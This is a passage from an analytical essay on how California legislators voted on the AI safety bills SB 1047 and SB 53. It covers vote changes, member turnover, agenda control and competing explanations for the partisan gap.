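| SB 1047: no | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| SB 1047: no recorded vote | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |

These are the 17 members whose recorded position changed.

| Change from SB 1047 to SB 53 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| No to aye | Irwin, Petrie-Norris, Valencia | Dixon, Sanchez |
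| No recorded vote to aye | Boerner, Nguyen, Ortega, Quirk-Silva | None |
| No to no recorded vote | Bains | Alanis, Davies, Joe Patterson, Ta |
| Aye to no recorded vote | Gabriel, McKinnor, Ramos | None |

Two of these changes probably reflect absences rather than changes of mind. Liz Ortega was on sick leave for the vote on SB 1047, and Tina McKinnor was probably out of the chamber for the vote on SB 53. According to the California State Assembly's Journal, the bill just before SB 53, on gambling, received 79 ayes, and McKinnor was the only member without a recorded vote. She also has no recorded vote on the bill that followed SB 53.

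The other four Democrats with no vote on SB 53, Jasmeet Bains, Jesse Gabriel, Corey Jackson and James Ramos, voted on both of those bills. They were probably in the chamber and chose not to vote on SB 53, though they could have added their votes on the other two bills later. Gabriel and Ramos had voted for SB 1047, so they seem to have become less supportive of Wiener's position.

Four of the six Republicans who changed position went from voting no to having no recorded vote, which made no difference to SB 53's chances. Laurie Davies, Joe Patterson and Tri Ta voted on the bills just before and after SB 53, so they probably weren't absent. Juan Alanis voted on the bill before it but not the one after. All four may have disliked SB 53 less than SB 1047, or they may have opposed it just as much and preferred not to say so.

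New members cast most of the Republican votes against SB 53. Five of the eight new Republicans voted no, compared with two of the 12 returning ones. If seven of the 20 Republicans had been picked at random to vote no, five or more would have been new members about 5 percent of the time (author's arithmetic). This suggests a difference between new and returning members, but the groups are small.

### Members who were in the Senate in 2025

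The Senate comparison is less certain because the September entries below rely on the inferred party split. In that split, 29 Democrats voted for SB 53, eight Republicans voted against it, and one Democrat and two Republicans did not vote. The May votes were on the spring text and come from FastDemocracy's copy of a legislative analysis.

| Senator | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, May 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
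|---|---|---|---|
| Becker (D) | No | Aye | Almost certainly aye |
| Grayson (D) | Aye | Aye | Probably aye |
| Reyes (D) | Aye | No recorded vote | Almost certainly aye |
| Weber Pierson (D) | Aye | Aye | Probably aye |
| Cervantes (D) | No recorded vote (sick leave) | No recorded vote | Probably aye |
| Megan Dahle (R) | No recorded vote | Aye | No, or no recorded vote |

There is stronger evidence that Becker and Reyes voted for SB 53. The California Senate's summary shows that Becker's SB 541, on electricity, and Reyes's SB 294, on workplace rights, also passed 29 to 8 on 13 September. Senators rarely miss votes on their own bills, so if the same 29 Democrats supported all three bills, Becker and Reyes were among them.

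Cervantes is a poor example of a member who changed position. She missed the vote on SB 1047 because she was ill, and FastDemocracy lists her among the senators who approved SB 53 in committee in March 2025.

At least 19 of the other 20 returning Democratic senators had voted for SB 1047 in August 2024. The only Democrat besides Becker who did not vote aye may have since left the Senate, in which case all 20 did. At most one of the 20 missed the vote on SB 53.

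Six Republican senators returned: Marie Alvarado-Gil, Shannon Grove, Brian Jones, Roger Niello, Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Kelly Seyarto. All six had voted against SB 1047. At least four of them voted against SB 53, and probably none voted aye. Opposition fell more in the Assembly, where six of the eight returning Republicans who had opposed SB 1047 did not vote against SB 53.

### What happened to the members who had broken with their party

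Five of the eight Democrats who opposed SB 1047 were still in office in September 2025. Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia voted for SB 53, and Becker almost certainly did. Bains did not vote. Evan Low, Kevin McCarty and Luz Rivas had left the Legislature.

The Democrats who replaced the three departing members all voted for SB 53: Patrick Ahrens in Low's district, Maggy Krell in McCarty's and Celeste Rodriguez in Rivas's, according to published results. Six of the seven Assembly districts whose Democratic members had voted no in 2024 therefore had a member voting aye in 2025, and three of those six members were new. That districts with new and returning members moved in the same direction suggests something affected Democrats generally, such as the bill's text or the politics around it, more than it suggests individuals changing their minds separately.

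Irwin supported SB 1047 in committee but opposed it on the floor, and she later voted for SB 53.

All three Republicans who voted for SB 1047 had left the Legislature by the time it voted on SB 53. Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron are missing from the Assembly's list of 80 members on 12 September 2025, and Scott Wilk is not among the 40 senators named in the analysis of the May vote. Every returning Republican had either opposed SB 1047 or not voted on it, so support among them could only stay at zero or rise.

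### How much came from changed positions and how much from turnover?

A party's aye percentage can rise because returning members change their votes, or because new members vote differently from the people they replaced. One way to separate these effects is to calculate what the percentage would have been if every returning member had repeated their 2024 vote and new members had voted as they did in 2025. The difference between the actual 2024 percentage and this hypothetical one is due to turnover, and the difference between the hypothetical percentage and the actual 2025 one is due to changed positions.

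If returning Assembly members had voted on SB 53 as they did on SB 1047, Democrats would have cast 51 ayes out of 60, or 85 percent. That total combines 34 ayes from the 43 returning Democrats with 17 from the new Democrats, all of whom voted for SB 53. Republicans would have cast two ayes out of 20, or 10 percent, because none of the 12 returning Republicans voted for SB 1047 and two of the eight new ones voted for SB 53.

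| Assembly | SB 1047 | Imagined figure | SB 53 | Due to turnover | Due to changed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All members** | | | | | |
| Democrats | 46 of 62 (74.2%) | 51 of 60 (85.0%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | +10.8 points | +6.7 points |
| Republicans | 2 of 17 (11.8%) | 2 of 20 (10.0%) | 4 of 20 (20.0%) | −1.8 points | +10.0 points |
| **Those who voted** | | | | | |
| Democrats | 46 of 53 (86.8%) | 51 of 55 (92.7%) | 55 of 55 (100%) | +5.9 points | +7.3 points |
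| Republicans | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | −4.8 points | +23.0 points |

Turnover accounts for 62 percent of the rise in Democratic support when all members are counted, and 45 percent when members who did not vote are excluded. The 62 percent figure stays the same without the doubtful changes by Ortega and McKinnor, because one added an aye vote and the other removed one.

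The rise in Republican support came entirely from Dixon and Sanchez. Turnover slightly lowered the party's percentage of supporters, because two supporters, Mathis and Waldron, left and two new ones, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson, joined while the caucus grew.

When the Senate is included, turnover and changed positions contributed more equally to the rise in Democratic support. Democratic support in the two chambers combined rose from 75 of 93 members (80.6 percent) to about 84 of 90 (93.3 percent). Turnover accounted for 5 to 7 percentage points of that rise and changed positions for 6 to 8, depending on which Democratic senators missed the two votes. Republican support rose from 3 of 26 members to 4 of 30. Turnover lowered it by about 5 points, and changed positions raised it by about 7 (author's calculations).

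Support among Assembly Democrats might have risen even without new members. Of the 19 Democrats who left the Assembly, four moved to the Senate and probably voted for SB 53 there in September. The other 15 had left the Legislature, and many of them would probably have supported the bill. Among the Democrats who stayed in the Assembly, 31 of the 34 who voted for SB 1047 also voted for SB 53, as did three of the four who voted against SB 1047 and four of the five with missing votes. If the 19 had changed their votes at the same rates, about 88 percent of the 2024 Democratic members would have voted for SB 53, compared with the 74 percent who voted for SB 1047. On that assumption, most of the rise would have happened without turnover. The estimate is rough because the rates for noes and missing votes rest on only nine people.

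### Why members may have changed

None of the members who changed position appears to have publicly explained why. Becker came closest with a July 2025 statement defending states' freedom to regulate AI, but he wasn't talking about SB 53. Any account of their motives has to rely on what changed between the two votes.

#### A milder bill

SB 53 lacked SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and Wiener softened it further before the Assembly voted. A California Legislature analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and withheld from the public developers' assessments of models used internally. GovBuddy's successive summaries show that he also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

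This is the simplest explanation for Irwin and Becker, who had both written AI bills based on disclosure. It also fits Dixon and Sanchez, who voted for SB 53 but did not generally side with Democrats. But it doesn't explain why Gabriel and Ramos supported the stricter bill and not the milder one, unless they thought SB 53 was too weak or had some unrelated reason. It also doesn't explain why Republican senators did not change position with their Assembly colleagues.

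#### Less opposition from industry

A March 2025 Senate committee analysis, copied by GovBuddy, lists 12 organisations supporting SB 53 and none opposing it. Trade groups opposed the bill later, once its text had changed to regulate developers directly, but Anthropic endorsed it, which it had not done for SB 1047. A member who had voted no in 2024 because technology companies objected could now point to one that supported the new bill.

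This explanation would be stronger if the members who switched had cited the companies' positions, or if their donors or local employers had dropped their objections, but no evidence of either was found. The explanation also overlaps with the previous one, because companies had less to oppose in a milder bill.

#### The governor's expected signature

Democrats had reason to think Newsom would accept a bill like SB 53. In his 2024 veto message, he wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted", and SB 53 required large developers to publish theirs. He had also set up the working group whose advice the bill was meant to follow. A Democrat who opposed SB 1047 to avoid a conflict with the governor could vote for SB 53.

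His signature wasn't certain, though. After the bill passed, MultiState described his decision as a replay of the SB 1047 debate. An expected signature can also make an aye vote harder, because a member who privately dislikes a bill can safely vote for it if a veto is likely, but has to live with the law if the governor signs it. This explanation also doesn't account well for Dixon and Sanchez, since Republicans had no obvious reason to help a Democratic governor.

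#### A changed view of AI risk

Members may have become more worried about catastrophic risk in the year between the votes. If so, they would probably have been more willing to support SB 53 even if it had been as strict as SB 1047. But they never voted on such a bill, and none of them is known to have expressed a new view of the danger. Support also grew in the three districts with new members, so it could increase without any individual changing their mind, although the new members may have taken the risk more seriously than their predecessors.

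A change in Washington could have had a similar effect without changing anyone's view of the risk. In August 2024, lobbyists urged legislators to wait for federal action. Newsom later cited safety guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing in his veto message. By March 2025, Wiener's office argued that California's role was "more critical than ever" because the new federal administration was removing safeguards. That argument would probably have appealed more to Democrats than to Republicans.

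#### Why the votes cannot settle it

On the same night as the SB 53 vote, Bains, Irwin and Petrie-Norris joined six other Democrats and all 20 Republicans in voting against SB 274, a bill on automated licence plate readers. It passed with exactly the 41 ayes it needed. Pressure for party unity is therefore a weak explanation for Irwin's and Petrie-Norris's votes on SB 53, though leaders may have cared less about SB 274.

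Beyond that, the votes can't show whether a member switched to aye because SB 53 had fewer drawbacks for her or because she had become more concerned about AI risk. Suppose a legislator votes aye when her concern about AI risk outweighs a bill's drawbacks for her, including its burden on companies and any trouble with lobbyists or the governor. On an invented scale, her concern is 5 and the drawbacks of SB 1047 are 7, so she votes no. She will vote aye on SB 53 if its drawbacks are 4 and her concern is still 5, but also if its drawbacks are still 7 and her concern has risen to 8.

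The text, the companies' positions, the governor's involvement and federal policy all changed between August 2024 and September 2025, before legislators voted on SB 53, so it is hard to tell from that vote which changes mattered. A later vote on a bill as strict as SB 1047 would help explain why members switched. If Irwin, Petrie-Norris and Valencia voted against it, the milder text would be the better explanation for their votes on SB 53, whereas a changed view of the risk would be more likely if they supported it despite opposition from the industry and the governor.

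## What can votes in a one-party chamber show about partisan coding?

The votes on SB 1047 and SB 53 can show how far apart the parties were, but not whether they disagreed about the dangers of AI. Democrats decided which bills reached the floor and could pass them without Republican votes, which tends to produce a party gap on any disputed bill. Votes on other bills help narrow down the reasons for the gap. For example, all nine Assembly Republicans who voted against SB 1047 voted for another of Scott Wiener's bills the same day, so they were not simply opposing him.

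### How the majority shapes the record

Legislators can only vote on what reaches them. In *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party in the U.S. House of Representatives has worked like a cartel since 1890, controlling nearly every stage of the process to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. In *Party Power or Preferences?* (2010), Cox, Kousser and McCubbins tested this idea in state legislatures, where they could compare votes with and without agenda control while legislators' preferences stayed much the same.

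They measured how often each party was "rolled", meaning that a bill passed without the support of most of the party's members. According to adambrown.info, a site with student notes on political science, the majority was rolled less often where it controlled the agenda, and the minority more often, though the effects were not massive. The strength of this control varies. In Texas, where Republicans have held both chambers for more than two decades, Shor and Kistner report that the Republican majority is rolled on about one floor vote in 20. They find that Democratic majorities generally have more influence over the agenda.

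SB 1047 and SB 53 passed all four of their final votes with most voting Democrats in favor and most voting Republicans opposed. Democrats' control over which bills reach a vote would produce the same result on most disputed bills, so this pattern is weak evidence that AI in particular had become a party issue.

Agenda control can also make legislators look more partisan than they are, an argument that the notes on adambrown.info attribute to an earlier paper by the same three political scientists. Suppose that in a chamber of 60 Democrats and 20 Republicans, members write ten AI bills. All the Democrats and none of the Republicans support six. All 20 Republicans and 25 moderate Democrats support the other four, which is enough to pass them. If all ten bills reach the floor, the moderates vote against most of their party four times. If Democratic leaders hold back those four, the moderates'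 voting records on AI bills show no votes against their party.

In California, the suspense file is one way the majority can stop bills before a floor vote. Both of Wiener's bills passed that step in both chambers. The record therefore covers two bills that Democratic leaders were willing to let through, and it can't show how members would have voted on bills that never reached the floor.

Amendments made before the floor vote also affect how the parties vote. A bill's author who needs 41 votes in a chamber with 60 or more Democrats will mostly make changes that win over hesitant Democrats. The author has little reason to offer Republicans anything, which was James Gallagher's complaint about how Democrats negotiate. As a result, the parties can vote differently even if they started with similar views of AI.

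### Votes that were not needed

Democrats cast 46 of the 48 Assembly ayes for SB 1047, which needed 41 to pass. It would have passed without any Republican votes, even if five more Democrats had withheld theirs. With the two Republican ayes, seven more Democrats could have done so. Democrats had an even larger margin in the other final votes (author's arithmetic).

| Final vote | Democratic ayes | Ayes needed | Democratic ayes to spare |
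|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Assembly | 46 | 41 | 5 |
| SB 1047, Senate | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| SB 53, Assembly | 55 | 41 | 14 |
| SB 53, Senate | 29* | 21 | 8* |

*Inferred party split.

These figures describe the final rolls. When the Assembly roll on SB 1047 first closed, the count was 41 to 9, with no votes to spare. Steve Bennett, who presented the bill, had just told members that he thought it was "a close bill". The CalMatters transcript shows that Jim Wood, who was presiding, called for members to vote eight times before closing the roll, compared with three times for the housing bill just before it.

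But a roll that closes at 41 doesn't prove that support was thin, because a presiding officer can stop as soon as a bill has enough votes. Later that afternoon, Wood closed the roll at 41 to 0 on AB 1780, a bill against legacy and donor preferences in university admissions, and the Assembly's Journal gives the bill's final total as 62 ayes. The eight calls on SB 1047 are better evidence that some members were reluctant.

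A legislator whose vote won't change the result can use it to send a message to voters, donors, party leaders or Congress. Wood made a similar case for the whole chamber when he urged members to "make a statement and pass the bill" in the hope of spurring Congress to act. A Republican could vote either way without being responsible for whether the bill passed.

Votes in a one-party chamber are useful for studying partisan coding because they can show which side members wanted to be seen on. They are poor evidence of what members privately believed, or of what they would have done if their vote had been decisive.

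Spare votes might also explain Democratic dissent, because leaders can let members oppose a bill that already has enough votes to pass. But they don't explain why dissent fell between the two bills. Almost as many Assembly Democrats could have withheld an aye on SB 53 as on SB 1047 without defeating the bill, but only five did, compared with 16 the year before.

### Why a Republican might have voted no

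At least five explanations fit a Republican vote against either bill. They predict different voting patterns on other bills, so comparing votes across bills can help distinguish some of them.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Can votes reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A party view of AI risk | Noes on bills about catastrophic risk, whoever writes them | Partly |
| General opposition to regulation | Noes on most new duties for business, and fewer noes when the duties are lighter | Partly |
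| Opposition to the author | Noes on Wiener's other bills | Largely |
| Industry influence | Noes that follow companies' positions, in both parties | Not without evidence on lobbying and donations |
| Leadership instruction | Nearly all Republicans voting the same way, with few missing votes | Votes can count against it but not prove it |

#### Opposition to Wiener

The votes count most clearly against the explanation that Republicans opposed SB 1047 because it was Scott Wiener's bill. Of the nine Assembly Republicans who opposed it, eight voted the same day for SB 966, his bill to license pharmacy benefit managers. The ninth, Laurie Davies, voted for SB 957, his bill on data collection.

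The 2025 votes fit the same pattern. The four Republicans who supported SB 53 (Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez) voted the same day against SB 59, Wiener's bill on changes of name and gender. Another Republican, Greg Wallis, supported SB 59 and opposed SB 53. The day before, the Assembly had passed Wiener's SB 79, which allows denser housing near public transit, by 41 to 17. Members of both parties voted on each side, according to Streetsblog California's *SB 79 Passes Assembly, Still Needs Senate “Concurrence” Before the Governor’s Desk* (2025).

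Republican votes for Wiener's less prominent bills can't rule out that some Republicans wanted to deny him a nationally famous victory.

#### Instructions from party leaders

Assembly Republicans sometimes voted as a bloc. On 12 September 2025, all 20 opposed a resolution to let the chamber take up bills after midnight, and all 20 opposed SB 763, a bill on business law. On SB 53 that night, seven voted no, four voted aye and nine had no recorded vote. Gallagher, their leader in 2024, did not vote on SB 1047. If leaders told Assembly Republicans to oppose SB 1047 and SB 53, many did not do so.

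Senate Republicans look more like a caucus following instructions, having voted 8 to 1 against SB 1047 and probably 8 to 0 against SB 53. But eight or nine senators who agree would vote the same way without instructions, so the votes can't confirm that there were any.

#### Regulation, industry and AI risk

General opposition to regulation explains some of the pattern. The share of Assembly Republicans voting no fell from 53 percent on SB 1047 to 35 percent on the milder SB 53 (author's arithmetic). The unanimous Republican vote against SB 763 also fits this explanation, though it is only one bill.

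But Republicans supported some new rules for large companies and some rules on AI. Thirteen of the 17 Assembly Republicans voted for SB 966. Fifteen voted for SB 942, which required large providers to label AI-generated content, on the same day as the SB 1047 vote. In 2025, 19 of the 20 Assembly Republicans, including all seven who opposed SB 53, voted for SB 11, another AI bill. They must have objected to something narrower, such as the duties that Wiener's bills placed on developers.

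A Republican could vote against those duties because he doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, or because he took the danger seriously but thought the duties would do more harm than good. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), a study based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive of regulation, including policies on AI safety, than Democratic ones. It also found that the parties were closer in their views of AI's effects than in their views of what government should do. If state legislators are similar, the parties could split on SB 1047 without disagreeing much about the risk. This is only a possibility, because the surveys covered local officials and came before both bills.

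The Senate's vote in May 2025 gives some support to the same conclusion. All ten Republican senators voted for the spring version of SB 53, so they were willing to help employees of AI developers report problems. That would be a little surprising if they saw the whole subject as a Democratic cause.

The floor debate on SB 1047 also lacked the party language that legislators used on other subjects, such as immigration. Five members spoke on the bill, including the Republican Devon Mathis, and all five supported it. Later that afternoon, four Republicans spoke against AB 1840, a bill to make undocumented immigrants eligible for state help with buying a home. One of them, Bill Essayli, said the public would have the ultimate say in November. Corey Jackson, a Democrat, blamed the Republican presidential candidate for blocking immigration reform. The Republicans who opposed SB 1047 did not speak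 against it, though members sometimes stay silent because they expect to lose.

Industry influence is the hardest explanation to test with votes. Business and technology groups opposed SB 1047, so a Republican who followed their wishes voted the same way as one who disliked regulation on principle. Records of meetings and donations would help, especially if they covered members who voted yes or did not vote.

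A bill with the same duties but broad support from AI companies would better separate members who follow the industry's position from those who oppose regulation. The first group should vote for it, while the second should still vote against it. SB 53 was only a partial test because the industry was divided over it.

### Why a Democrat might have voted aye

Democratic ayes are at least as hard to interpret. A Democrat might have voted aye because they believed in the bill, were loyal to Wiener or the leadership, or expected Newsom to make the real decision.

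Three Democrats besides Bennett spoke for SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, and their speeches are the best evidence of belief. Rick Chavez Zbur read out part of the definition of critical harm and called the bill a light touch. Al Muratsuchi said he had noticed warnings from one of the "godfathers" of AI that it could be an existential threat to humanity. He had also asked one of the bill's sponsors whether it would drive developers out of California. But Muratsuchi said he did not fully understand the complexities of AI, and Wood admitted knowing very little about it. Both seem to have relied on experts, sponsors or colleagues, as legislators voting on hundreds of bills normally do, so it is hard to tell whether they believed the arguments for the bill or trusted the people who made them.

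Democrats vote aye on nearly every Democratic bill, as party loyalty alone would lead them to do, so an aye reveals little about a member's opinion of a particular bill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the Democrats believe in a bill and always vote for it, while the other half don't believe in it but vote for it 90 percent of the time out of loyalty. If a Democrat votes aye, the chance that she believes in the bill rises only from 50 to about 53 percent. If the doubters vote aye out of loyalty only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because the vote is risky, the chance rises to 71 percent. A politically risky aye would therefore be more informative.

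In the same example, a Democrat who does not vote aye is certainly a doubter. Real legislators also miss votes because they are ill or out of the room, so the inference is weaker for them. Even so, the 16 Assembly Democrats who did not vote aye on SB 1047 are more informative than the 46 who did.

If doubtful Democrats had voted for SB 1047 only because they expected a veto, the party's support should have fallen on SB 53, which Newsom looked more likely to sign. Instead, it rose from 74 to 92 percent in the Assembly. But SB 53 was also milder, which could easily have offset any votes lost because Newsom was more likely to sign it.

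The Senate never voted on whether to override Newsom's veto of SB 1047. An override vote would have made the three motives easier to tell apart. Members who were mainly loyal to Democratic leaders, or who had relied on Newsom to stop the bill, would have had good reason not to override him, while those who believed strongly in the bill might have voted aye again.

### Two bills, one author and one state

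The Republican votes are especially hard to interpret because the numbers are small. Republican support in the Assembly rose from 2 of 17 members to 4 of 20. If those six ayes had been assigned at random among the 37 positions, the 2025 group would have received at least four of them about 41 percent of the time, so the rise could easily be due to chance. The Democratic change is harder to attribute to chance. If the 21 cases of a Democrat not voting aye had been assigned at random, at least 16 would have fallen in 2024 only about 1 percent of the time (author's arithmetic). Both calculations are rough guides because they treat the two years as separate groups, although many members served in both.

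Both bills also had the same author, Wiener, so comparing them can't show how much his name mattered, though his other bills suggest that it mattered little by itself. A California Republican's bill on catastrophic risk would be a much better test. If Republicans supported it and Democrats opposed it, the author's party would look more important than the subject.

California is also an unusual place to look for a national pattern because much of the AI industry is there. Democrats there may worry more about losing companies than Democrats elsewhere, which could make them less likely to vote for AI regulation. They may also hear more from researchers who are worried about the technology, which could make them more likely to vote for it.

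A bigger problem is that every California Republican in these votes was also in the minority. They may have opposed the bills because they were Republicans, or because a minority has little say over a bill's contents and little to gain from helping the majority pass it. No vote in this Legislature can separate the two explanations, because there was no Republican majority for comparison. Votes in a state with a Republican majority, such as Texas, could help. If Republicans there passed similar bills and Democrats opposed them, minority status would explain the California votes better than a party view of AI would.

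Legislators' votes are also a poor guide to what ordinary Democrats and Republicans think. Masket and Noel found that Republicans in the California legislature tended to be to the right of their districts, with only six exceptions in 2003–6, and Democrats to the left. Legislators can therefore be far apart even when voters are much closer together.

### What the votes can still show

Far more Democrats than Republicans supported both final bills, and that gap is the same size even if every Republican no vote came from dislike of regulation. It matters to a bill's author looking for votes. It could also contribute to partisan coding later, because voters and other politicians may learn from a roll call which party is on which side, and a dispute about business regulation can then become a party position on AI.

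Dissent within the majority party is informative because agenda control and party loyalty both make it less likely. Leaders had let SB 1047 reach the floor, a fellow Democrat had written it, and Democrats rarely vote no. Seven Assembly Democrats still voted against it, which shows that the party had no position on the bill that all its members felt bound to follow.

Jacqui Irwin opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported SB 53 in 2025. She represented the same district for the same party in both years, so neither her party nor her district can by itself explain the change.
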